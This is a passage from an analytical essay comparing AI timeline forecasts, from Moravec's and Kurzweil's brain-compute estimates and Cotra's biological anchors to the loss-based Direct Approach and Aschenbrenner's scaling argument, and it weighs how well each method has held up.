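| 2010–2020 | Learn from reward and punishment, like a small mammal |
| 2020–2030 | Simulate their actions before acting, perhaps as smart as monkeys |
| 2030–2040 | Reason, with most human abilities |
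| 2050 onwards | Could replace people in every essential task |

In a later magazine article, *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec again expected machines running 10¹⁴ instructions a second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

### Kurzweil's count of connections

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Sandberg had reached 10¹⁶ the year before by counting signals between small groups of neurons. Kurzweil kept a figure of about 10¹⁶ in *The Singularity is Near* (2005), but the book's appendix bases it on the computation needed to reproduce the function of every brain region, which is less than simulating each neuron and connection in detail would take.

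By 2024, when he published *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil had lowered his brain estimate to 10¹⁴, the same as Moravec's. He still predicted human-level AI in 2029, as he had since 1999. In 2000 he had argued that errors in the brain estimate hardly matter, because a thousandfold error would move the date by only nine years. By that rule, a hundredfold reduction should have brought the date forward by about six years. It didn't, so something other than the calculation must be keeping the date at 2029.

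Kurzweil also predicted a "Singularity", a far larger upheaval, for about 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs his argument. In the early 2030s, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations a second, and the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing. A year's purchases would supply 10²⁶ calculations a second, equal to ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each. Kurzweil didn't think this would be enough for a Singularity, so he chose a later year. AI Impacts concludes that the date rests largely on extrapolating hardware and guessing how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society.

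Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) draws on conversations with more than 30 experts and compares four methods of estimating the brain's computing power. One of them, like Moravec's, extrapolates from programs that do the job of some part of the brain. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith writes that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He puts the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at less than 10%. His estimates based on how neurons work run from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If hardware improves by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, as in Epoch AI's model, that range alone represents about 24 years of progress.

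### Why software was supposed to follow

Moravec and Kurzweil both knew that a fast computer is useless without the right program. Moravec thought slow machines had held back AI software. Between 1960 and 1990, computers became 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers moved to cheaper ones that still ran at about a million instructions a second. After 1990, the computing power available to them doubled every year, and programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. Harder computer vision tasks also needed faster machines, since tracking a white line took a million instructions a second and following a road took a hundred million.

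The economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec had picked his examples from chess, vision and speech, which many AI researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing. Those researchers worked on problems they thought were limited by the amount of knowledge in a program. Hanson argued that if they were right, there was no reason to expect progress on those problems to keep pace with hardware.

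Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs huge amounts of both computing power and knowledge. He expected companies to supply the knowledge by improving commercial robots through trial and error. Evolution had needed at most 10¹⁸ survival experiments to produce intelligence, so he assumed engineers could manage with a feasible number. In his example, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have fast enough machines in year 20. Ten researchers with the same budget would have them in year 14, but he thought they couldn't do enough trial and error. Hanson replied that a proper forecast would need the number of trials and the cost of each, which Moravec did not have.

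Language models have since provided evidence for Moravec's general claim that AI improves with computing power. They also partly resolve Hanson's objection, because they use compute to learn knowledge from text. But Moravec expected the knowledge to come from robots, and he had no way to work out how much compute it would take to acquire.

In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), Kurzweil expected the software of human intelligence to come from copying the brain, and he compared the effort to work out how the brain functions with the Human Genome Project. Developers didn't build today's language models by copying the brain. If human-level AI does arrive in 2029, the year Kurzweil predicted, its software will not have come about the way he expected.

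### When the hardware arrived

Moravec's supercomputer forecast came true early. He reports that Virginia Tech connected 1,100 Macintosh computers in 2004 for about $6 million and measured more than 10¹³ operations a second. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed 10¹⁴ in 2005, and Japan's K computer passed 10¹⁶ in 2011.

AI was far below human level in 2004. Moravec's company was building vehicles that steered themselves by sight with about 10⁹ operations a second, which he compared to the brainpower of a guppy. However, robotics researchers couldn't use the big computers, so AI's shortfall in 2004 is weak evidence of what they could have done with 10¹³ operations a second.

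It's less clear when $1,000 first bought 10¹⁴ operations a second. In an interview with Science Friday, Kurzweil gave the latest figure as 135 billion calculations a second per dollar, or 1.35 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, which would meet Moravec's target before his 2030 deadline. The number is rough, because the total growth since 1939 that he gave with it is about four times what his own figures imply. Epoch AI's assumption for 2023 is much lower, at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar over a chip's life. If the chip lasts three years, $1,000 buys an average of about 4 × 10¹² operations a second, which would reach 10¹⁴ around 2031 if it grew by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year. Peak speeds are higher than averages over years of use, which may explain some of the difference. On either figure, Moravec's 1998 price forecast was accurate to within a few years.

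But matching the brain's speed hasn't been enough to produce human-level AI. Colossus 2, the data centre in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. Together they can perform about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations a second, which is about 15 million times Moravec's estimate for the brain and slightly above the level Carlsmith thought the brain was very unlikely to need.

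One reason is that running a trained system takes far less computation than training it. A machine performing 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 7,600 years to repeat GPT-4's training, which used an estimated 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Moravec partly foresaw this in 1998, when he suggested that factories might train robots on computers a thousand times as powerful as the ones inside them, then copy the results. But his date for hardware parity didn't allow for training, and even at 10¹⁷ operations a second, training GPT-4 would take nearly eight years.

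### Cotra's training anchors

Cotra's model puts training at the centre. It treats the brain as a guide to how large a transformative model would be, at around 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of operation, and then estimates the total FLOP needed to train it. Since nobody knew which comparison was right, she used several anchors:

- Lifetime: the computing a brain does while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds, this is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra's median for this anchor was about 10²⁸, because she expected machines to learn less efficiently than children.
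- Neural network: the compute needed to train a brain-sized network with the methods of 2020. There are three versions, for short, medium and long tasks.
- Genome: the same kind of calculation for a network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.
- Evolution: all the computing done by nervous systems since they first evolved, about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Cotra gave most of the weight to the neural network anchors. They depend on how long a model must run before it gets feedback, which she called the horizon. A model that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and needs 10¹⁴ training examples would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train if each example takes a second, and about 10³⁵ if each takes a day.

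Cotra weighted the anchors by how likely she thought each was, which gave a combined estimate of around 10³³ FLOP, and compared this with a projection of effective compute. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, reports the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. These are dates by which someone could afford to train it, so building it might take longer. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* notes that Cotra's conservative assumptions gave a median of 2090 and her aggressive ones 2040.

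Two years later, Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She changed her estimate because she had lowered her bar for what would count as transformative, had come to think that training on short tasks might be enough, and had seen faster progress than she expected. The assumption about short tasks alone can change the compute requirement by several orders of magnitude, as the example above shows.

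Training runs have since passed the lowest figure in the biological anchors model, which is the computation a human brain performs during childhood at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Grok 4's training used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times that figure. If the childhood figure were enough with current methods, transformative AI should already exist. Cotra's adjusted median for the lifetime anchor, 10²⁸ FLOP, is still about 20 times the Grok 4 estimate.

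### Can brains and computers be compared at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), written largely as imaginary conversations with Moravec and others. His central argument is an analogy with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that human-level AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because computers use energy very differently from brains. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing computing power seems more sensible only because people know less about how brains compute than about how they use food.

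The analogy isn't entirely fair to Moravec, who compared the computing that a retina and a program needed for the same task. But his own figures show that this comparison generalises poorly to other tasks. He credits the brain with 10¹⁴ instructions a second on tasks such as vision, and with less than one on arithmetic. Nobody knows where between those figures abilities such as scientific research fall, and the answer also depends on how good the program is.

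Yudkowsky also argues from history. He says that biological estimates have never worked, and that two years before the end of the world someone will publish another one putting AGI 30 years away. His imaginary Moravec expects strong AI in about 2010, but the real Moravec gave that date for a sufficiently fast supercomputer. Moravec's schedule for human-level machines runs to 2050 and Kurzweil's date is 2029, so neither forecast has failed yet. As Alexander presents it, Open Philanthropy's response is that Cotra's method would also have pointed to about 2050 if someone had applied it in earlier years. That would mean its date has not kept receding, though this also depends on choosing the inputs with hindsight.

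Karnofsky, who had commissioned work of this kind at Open Philanthropy, answered that Yudkowsky had misread the model's purpose. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he objects to the suggestion that the model assumes transformative AI will come from the machine learning methods of 2020. The model estimates when brute-force training with those methods would become affordable. A better method could arrive sooner, and training could take longer if developers lack suitable data or if some tasks can't be learned by trial and error. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he uses the model to limit the range of plausible dates. He agrees with most of the criticisms he has heard of it, and says it is no argument against expecting AI sooner for other reasons.

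This reply answers the energy analogy, because an upper bound doesn't require AI to compute the way a brain does. Yudkowsky had anticipated it in his essay, where he argues that people who don't know how to build AI could need more computing than biology did, in which case the figure isn't an upper bound. But if better methods are likely to arrive first, the model's dates will predictably be too late. The bound also holds only if training a brain-sized network on enough examples would work, which no comparison with the brain can establish.

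Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits the report with foreseeing the importance of scale and the current AI boom, but considers a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. He says the current debate is over dates between the late 2020s and the 2040s, except among people who expect today's methods to fail. The growth assumptions explain much of the change. For the lifetime anchor, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every three and a half years, whereas threefold yearly progress halves it in under eight months.

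If effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year from Grok 4's level in 2025, it reaches Cotra's 10³³ FLOP around 2030, even without counting the algorithmic gains made before Grok 4. At 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, it reaches that level around 2046. Karnofsky's version of the argument therefore still counts against very late dates, if brute-force training would work. But it doesn't favor 2030 over 2046, because both dates rest on the same biological estimate.

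## Loss-based and hardware-based forecasts compared

Cotra's biological anchors model and Epoch AI's Direct Approach project future compute in much the same way, from spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. One reader of Barnett's proposal called this breakdown the useful core of Cotra's model and noted that Barnett had kept it. The reader entered Barnett's range for the compute required, 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP, into a separate model in which AI speeds up research, and got dates between 2029 and 2044. Doubling the assumed returns to software research changed the range to 2027–2033.

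Cotra and Barnett differ mainly in where they get the threshold. They differ more sharply from Moravec and Kurzweil, who base their dates on the price of computing and don't allow for the cost of training.

| | Hardware parity | Loss threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity extrapolated | Operations per second that $1,000 buys | Loss on text as training compute grows |
| How well the trend held | Moravec's 1998 price forecast was right to within a few years | OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss accurately, but the 2022 law's constants needed correcting |
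| Threshold | 10¹⁴ operations a second (Moravec) or 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil, until 2024) | About 0.017 nats above the irreducible loss, for one paper at the median slowdown |
| Grounds for the threshold | The brain's size relative to the retina, or a count of its connections | The length of a paper, and a staff poll on how slowly experts notice machine text |
| What must be added to reach ability | A program as good as the brain's, and the compute to train it | A reason to think that text which passes for human contains sound science |
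| What could have refuted it early | Computing prices levelling off, or machines missing the abilities predicted for their speed | Loss levelling off, or larger models' text being no harder to recognise |

### Inputs and outputs

A computer performs as many operations per second on a bad program as on a good one. The price of computing therefore couldn't settle whether human-level AI needed faster computers, which Moravec and his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, disagreed about in the 1970s. As Moravec recalls, McCarthy thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Loss, by contrast, measures how well a system does its task, so both a better method and a bigger computer can lower it.

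Moravec (1998) did plot one curve of this kind in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, showing that the ratings of chess programs rose from 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. He credits a few good ideas, stored openings and endings, and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could examine. If the whole gain came from examining more move sequences, each tenfold increase added about 270 points.

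People and programs have chess ratings on the same scale, so a forecaster could extend the trend in programs' ratings to the world champion's rating and read off a date. The loss curve has no comparable human level to reach, because even small models predict tokens better than people do, so Barnett and Besiroglu had to construct their threshold from judges and papers.

### Testing the forecasts early

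The hardware trend has the longer record. Moravec's AI forecast required a 200,000-fold improvement in the computing power available to AI programs, and his price forecast held for nearly three decades. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss across a 10,000-fold increase in compute, but only for a single training run.

Some of the regularity in hardware progress came from the industry's planning. Sarma and colleagues describe how chip companies and investors used Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a shared target. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The spending trend in Epoch AI's model may work similarly, since AI companies try to keep up with their rivals. Expectations have much less effect on how far extra compute lowers the loss.

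The tests of the loss law are also more relevant because they concern language models, the systems whose abilities are in question. Moravec's successful forecast showed that he understood the market for computers.

Researchers could test the Direct Approach long before any model reached its threshold. Under the approach, the length of text that passes as human is inversely proportional to the model's reducible loss, and the slowdown factor cancels out of the ratio between two models' lengths if the same judges assess both. Ten times the compute should therefore lengthen the passage by about 42% with the original 2022 constants, or 51% with the corrected ones. With the original constants and the median slowdown, Chinchilla's text should pass as human for about 380 tokens, and text from a model trained with Grok 4's estimated compute for about 1,100. If experts needed no more text to recognise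 the larger model, that would cast serious doubt on the method. The test would need models without post-training, because post-training changes how they write.

Hardware forecasts had intermediate tests too. Moravec estimated that a robot would need 10⁹ instructions a second for a rough sense of three-dimensional space, and 10¹⁰ to find objects in clutter. His data stopped there, four orders of magnitude below his estimate for the brain. The Direct Approach has a similar gap, since its requirement for a paper-length text is 400 to 40,000 times Grok 4's estimated compute, depending on the constants.

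### Judgement in the threshold

Both kinds of forecast depend on a chosen threshold, and an error in that choice matters more in loss-based forecasts. If Moravec's figure for the brain was ten times too low, correcting it would delay the date by about six years, assuming chips improve by 0.17 orders of magnitude a year, as in Epoch AI's model. If the slowdown factor is ten times too high, the original scaling law makes the compute requirement 6.5 orders of magnitude too low. Correcting that would delay the date by more than five years if effective compute grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, and by more than twenty if it grows by 0.3.

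The order of magnitude of the 2 × 10³¹ FLOP requirement depends on a staff poll, but the precision of the loss curve can make the figure look like a measurement.

Barnett argued that his approach was still an improvement on biological anchors. He wrote that brain-based models had no record of anticipating developments in AI, and that Cotra's required a lot of guesswork before it produced any result. His strongest point is that an experiment could measure the slowdown factor, whereas testing today's models can't show whether the brain is the right guide to the size of a transformative model. But until someone does the experiment, his compute requirement is almost as uncertain as Cotra's.

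A steadily falling loss also does not guarantee that developers will reach the threshold. The online essay *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* describes a program that stores all its training text and looks up what usually comes next. With enough text and memory, its loss would also fall to the entropy of language, but nobody could supply enough. The case for language models therefore depends on how fast their loss falls, and researchers have measured that rate only at the scales they have tried.

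The essay also gives examples of methods that solved part of a problem and went no further. Searching through moves with rules of thumb was enough to beat every human at chess, but not at Go. This weakens one of Moravec's arguments, since he used Deep Blue's success at chess to support his estimate for the whole brain.

### Animals and school grades

Moravec made his curve easier to interpret by comparing machines with animals. By his conversion rate, a robot running 100 million instructions a second matches a housefly, which has about 100,000 neurons. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted that by 2010 person-sized robots would have abilities similar in many ways to a lizard's, and would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage.

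In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschooler, GPT-3 to an elementary school pupil and GPT-4 to a smart high school student. He estimated that effective compute had grown by 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and would grow by about five more by the end of 2027. He thought another jump of the same size could plausibly produce a model able to do an AI researcher's job.

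Moravec could calculate an animal's place on the curve before any machine reached it, so his labels could turn out wrong. In 2010 people could buy robot vacuum cleaners, but not a person-sized robot that did the other chores. Aschenbrenner chose his first three labels after seeing what the models could do, so only his AI researcher label is a prediction. Lawfare calls the comparison with a bright high school student the first leap of faith in his argument. Aschenbrenner himself calls such comparisons difficult and flawed, and says the error bars on his forecast are large.

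School grades also have no fixed unit. Aschenbrenner says that AI was developing about three times as fast as a child. Four more years at that rate would take the high school student to about age 30, but people change far less between 17 and 30 than between 4 and 17. The loss curve doesn't support equal steps either. With the original constants, five orders of magnitude of compute remove about 83% of the reducible loss. The next five remove 83% of what is left, or 14% of the original amount. The second reduction might matter as much as the first, but the curve can't show that it does.

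Both comparisons suggest that machines will acquire abilities in the order that animals or children do. Moravec expected reasoning to come last, in the 2030s. But language models were passing exams in 2023, while robots still struggled with housework. *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling* notes that GPT-3 could play decent chess but couldn't solve a small maze described in words. The essay argues that people have often been wrong about which problems are harder and which abilities depend on others.

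Aschenbrenner's growth forecast has held up better than can be judged from his labels. He expected training compute to grow by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, and Epoch AI estimates that it has grown by 0.7 a year since 2020. He also expected large gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes such as letting a model reason for longer, and developers have since made such changes. Those gains don't depend on lowering the pretraining loss, so his forecast relies on the loss curve less than it seems to. The AI researcher he predicted hasn't arrived, though his forecast has more than a year left to run, and OpenAI's automated research intern still needs human help with many longer tasks.

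### The case that forecasters misread scaling

Sarma and colleagues cite the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the view that AI will transform the economy slowly. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that people misunderstand why scaling looks predictable. They pointed out that scaling laws describe how well models predict text, but no law governs when the new abilities users care about will appear.

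Aschenbrenner answers that benchmark scores also follow clear trends, usually once someone finds the right way to plot them. He cites OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding scores. Extrapolating scores works for tasks that models can already do some of the time. Narayanan and Kapoor are right about abilities that no model has shown, because there are no scores to plot.

Later results have weakened some of their other claims. They leaned towards the view that language models can do little beyond the tasks in their training text, and mentioned the models' poor results on tests of learning unfamiliar tasks. By February 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles designed to resist memorisation. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3. Sarma and colleagues caution that high scores on such puzzles may partly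 reflect methods suited to the format, but models no longer do poorly on them.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main conclusion was that scaling alone has virtually no chance of leading to AGI. This remains untested, because developers also used reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that training a model on its own attempts, as with Go programs, might be valuable for writing code, but they expected it to work in few other areas. So far, the evidence for such training is indeed strongest where software can check the answers.

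They also warned that a trend line does not show when the trend is about to end. Processor clock speeds levelled off in the 2000s, when manufacturers decided that further increases cost too much and did little good. Airliners stopped getting faster in the 1970s because airlines cared more about fuel use than speed.

The clock speed example also shows how much a forecast depends on which quantity it extrapolates. A forecast based on clock speed would have failed, but Moravec had extrapolated total computing power per dollar, which kept growing as manufacturers put more processors on each chip. Pretraining loss could turn out to be more like clock speed. OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than it used for GPT-4.5, and relied on post-training to improve it.

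### No resolved forecasts

Sarma and colleagues wrote their review for RAND, a research institute. They used language models to draft most of the text and checked the results. They rate the robustness of several kinds of evidence about AI timelines. Trends in computing power get a high rating, the continuation of scaling laws a medium one, and specific dates a low one. The ratings reflect how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how accurate past forecasts were.

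They accept that scaling laws are regular, but call the relationship between loss and general intelligence unclear. They say the step from brain-equivalent computing to AGI in hardware-based forecasts is "assumed rather than demonstrated". Nobody can check how well calibrated forecasters are on AGI, they add, because no forecast of its arrival has come true. They cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI in which experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed.

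This is right about the final date, but forecasters have results for some of the steps. Moravec's forecasts of hardware prices and OpenAI's prediction of loss turned out well, while the 2022 tournament's forecasts of spending turned out badly. Such results help forecasters estimate future compute and loss, but are little help in determining which loss, or how many operations per second, would be enough to transform the economy. Skill at short-term questions may not carry over to that one.

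### If the date turns out to be right

Moravec's and Kurzweil's dates look much less eccentric than they used to. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, although Metaculus's definition of AGI is easier to meet than many others. They also report that Epoch AI's model gave a median of about 2033 as of March 2026, four years after Kurzweil's 2029. Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2026 gave a median of 2050, the year by which Moravec expected robots that could replace people in every essential task.

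Both men deserve credit for expecting AI to improve with computing power when many researchers thought speed wasn't the main obstacle. That belief was enough to put human-level AI in the first half of this century. Getting the year right would be weaker evidence for their methods, partly because so many people have made predictions. If 95 predicted dates were spread evenly over a century, about seven would fall within three years of the correct one by chance.

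A good method should also give a different date when its inputs change. Kurzweil kept 2029 after cutting his estimate of the brain's computing power a hundredfold. His calculation also leaves out how much companies spend on training. Grok 4 cost an estimated $500 million to train. If no company had been willing to spend more than $10 million on a training run, the largest run would have had a fiftieth of Grok 4's compute. Chips improving at the rate Epoch AI estimates would need about ten years to make up that difference, but Kurzweil's method would still have given 2029.

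The Direct Approach takes spending into account, but it could also be right about the date for the wrong reason. Suppose transformative AI arrives in 2033 because reinforcement learning has produced excellent researchers whose prose any editor can recognise as a machine's. This would be consistent with Barnett and Besiroglu's claim, which is only an upper bound on the compute required, but the models would not have become transformative by passing for human. It would be evidence against the method if experts couldn't tell models' papers from scientists' work and science still went on at its usual pace.
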